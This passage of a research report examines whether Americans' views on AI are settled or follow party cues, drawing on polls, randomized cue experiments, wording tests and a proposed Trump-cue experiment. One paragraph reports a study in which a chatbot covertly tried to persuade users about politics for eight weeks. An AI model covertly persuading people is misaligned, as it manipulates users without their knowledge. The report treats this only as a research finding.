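Panels can show that Republicans changed their minds after Trump took a position, but other events at the time could also explain the change. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who hears the position. Trump had endorsed both liberal and conservative versions of the same policies, which Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They told some respondents that he backed the liberal version and others that he backed the conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction. People who called themselves conservatives were also among the most likely to follow him, though they should have resisted a liberal policy most.

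That is good evidence that many people will take a position from a leader, but weaker evidence that they have no views of their own, because respondents in such an experiment get only a leader's name and one sentence, with no argument about the policy. Experiments that give people more information have found different results. John Bullock (2011) gave people both party leaders' positions and a substantial description of a policy, and the description generally affected them at least as much. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues. Leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but people were no less open to an argument when they heard that their own leader disagreed with it.

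These results conflict less than they appear to, because people seem to treat a leader's position as one consideration among several and to rely on it most when they have few others. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, reviews earlier research in which cues from politicians worked best on complicated issues and among people with little knowledge of politics or interest in it. AI is complicated, and few people follow AI policy, so cues should be powerful. But AI is also more familiar to people than trade agreements are. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, or whose electricity bill has risen, can draw on that experience as well as on what politicians say.

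Voters can follow party cues only once parties give them, and on AI those cues came late. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policies, including more controversial regulation, partly because the parties had not yet taken recognisable positions. If voters are learning from politicians, the party gap among voters should widen a little after the gap among politicians does. September polls by YouGov and AP-NORC fit this timing, with Republicans noticeably less worried than Democrats after Trump had attacked the "doomers".

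### Experiments on opinion about AI

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear Trump's or either party's position on AI. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) analyses American media coverage of AI, but coverage from before 2024 predates the political cues that matter here. The registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled for August to November 2026, comes closer. Participants report what they expect from AI, then reflect on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position. They also divide $100 between four organisations and give their views on policies such as job retraining and national security. The experiment will test whether, for example, people judge AI differently when they think of themselves as workers, but not whether they follow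 a party leader.

According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. This was not a cue experiment, because the statements differ in content as well as speaker, so the result could reflect what the men said, who they are, or both. The institute, a conservative think tank that favours making AI companies liable for harm, chose the statements. The poll shows that Republican voters hear more than one cue from their own side.

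Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment on how reading about AI affects people's views of it. They recruited Americans through the paid survey site Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups of 162 to 191 people read neutral explanations of either chatbots or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Some explanations used human-like language, such as describing how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others described mechanisms. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

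Human-like wording made little or no difference to opinions, but reading the articles about catastrophe made people more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change. For the impact on society, the data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had really changed as if it had not. This figure measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

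Opinion about AI's effects on society therefore moved within one sitting, which suggests that many people don't hold it very firmly. Views on whether AI will replace human workers changed little or not at all, although people had just read about large-scale harms. This opinion may be firmer, since work was also the subject on which young adults' fears grew most between 2024 and 2026, but the articles may also have said little about jobs. The main test didn't compare the catastrophe group with people who read neutral articles, so some people may have answered as they thought the researchers expected. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the changes had lasted.

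An experiment on political views, rather than attitudes to AI, suggests that opinions are harder to move outside a single sitting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports on a platform with a chatbot that covertly tried to persuade its users. Hou and colleagues measured opinions only straight after people read articles about catastrophe, and a shift of that kind may not last two months. The persuasion in the eight-week experiment was also hidden, unlike the articles, which could also explain the weaker effect. Researchers invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who took part were more engaged in politics than most voters, so the result may differ for other people.

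### Tests of wording

Much of the public's apparent uncertainty about AI may come from people understanding the word differently. In 2025, Americans were about evenly split when Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, published in an online newsletter, reports a repeat of one of these polls with 500 adults, followed by AI-assisted interviews about what they had in mind. They weren't all judging the same thing, so two people could give opposite answers without disagreeing if, for example, one was thinking of a satnav and the other of a robot soldier.

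This favours Achen's explanation over Converse's. It may also partly explain differences by age, if young adults picture a chatbot and older adults picture something from the news. However, 500 people are too few to compare age groups precisely. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "chatbots like ChatGPT". If the age gap differed greatly between the halves, part of the apparent difference in attitude would come from how people understand the term.

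Trade-off questions test whether people still hold a view after hearing its drawbacks. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The polling firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than didn't, even when the question mentioned China. They were much more closely divided on Scott Rasmussen's question, which also mentioned China. The preference for rules therefore persists when a question states a drawback, but the size of the majority depends on how the pollster describes that drawback.

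### The experiment that is missing

In May 2026 Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI systems, and in September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Researchers could therefore repeat Barber and Pope's experiment on AI policy without inventing any material.

Researchers could ask every respondent whether the government should test advanced AI systems before companies release them. A random third would get only the question. Another third would first read that Trump's White House had considered such tests, and the rest would first read what Trump wrote in September. If Republicans' support for testing were much higher in the second group than in the third, most of them would be following Trump. If it were about the same in all three groups, they would have a view of their own. Interviewing everyone again six weeks later, with no names mentioned,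 would show whether any effect lasted. Ma and Miles (2025) used a similar design in *Uncertain Signals*, randomising the parties' stances on an invented free trade agreement.

The main difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, assuming the design effect of 1.5 used for most polls in this report, researchers would need about 590 Republicans in each group, or nearly 1,800 in all. To test whether young Republicans follow Trump less than older ones do, they would need about 1,180 people in each combination of age and version to detect a 10-point difference in the effect. Harvard's poll, one of the largest of young people, has around 510 young Republicans. Several universities would probably have to share the cost.

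### Signs of a settled attitude

Six signs help distinguish a settled attitude from a reaction to politics. None is decisive alone, and the findings on AI show some of them but not others.

| Sign of a settled attitude | AI findings that show it | AI findings that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It outlasts a change of president | Concern among all adults, at 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI, which reversed by party |
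| The same people repeat it months later | Expected effect on the country, which barely moved on average | Opposition to data centres, still growing in 2026 |
| It doesn't depend on a politician's name | Preference for safety over innovation, 7 points apart by party | Approval of Trump's handling of AI, 36 points apart |
| It survives a stated cost | Majority support for rules even if China takes the lead | Republicans' answers to Rasmussen's question, with many voters unsure |
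| Different wordings agree | Young adults' turn against AI, in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys | Whether the public as a whole is optimistic |
| People act on it | Local votes against data centres | Young adults' use of chatbots, which rose with their worry |

Opposition to data centres is hard to classify by these signs. It moved 12 points in four months, more than a settled attitude would, but it rose in both parties while a Republican president was promoting construction. People seem to have been learning about something that affects them, and opinions formed that way may settle quickly.

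Whether people act on their opinions is an imperfect sign of how firmly they hold them, because behaviour also depends on other things. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of workers and found a lasting party gap in AI use at work. At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI weekly or daily in their jobs, although Democrats are now the more worried party. Democrats more often work in occupations where AI is useful, so their higher use is poor evidence that their worry is insincere.

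Young adults' pessimism about AI clearly varies with question wording. It is too early to tell whether it also varies with who is president, since nearly all of the rise came after August 2024 and most of it under Trump. A Democratic victory in 2028 would test this. If young Democrats then became much less worried and young Republicans became more worried, the present worry would look largely political. If both groups stayed as worried as they are now, it would look like an attitude to the technology, or to the job market that young people associate with it.
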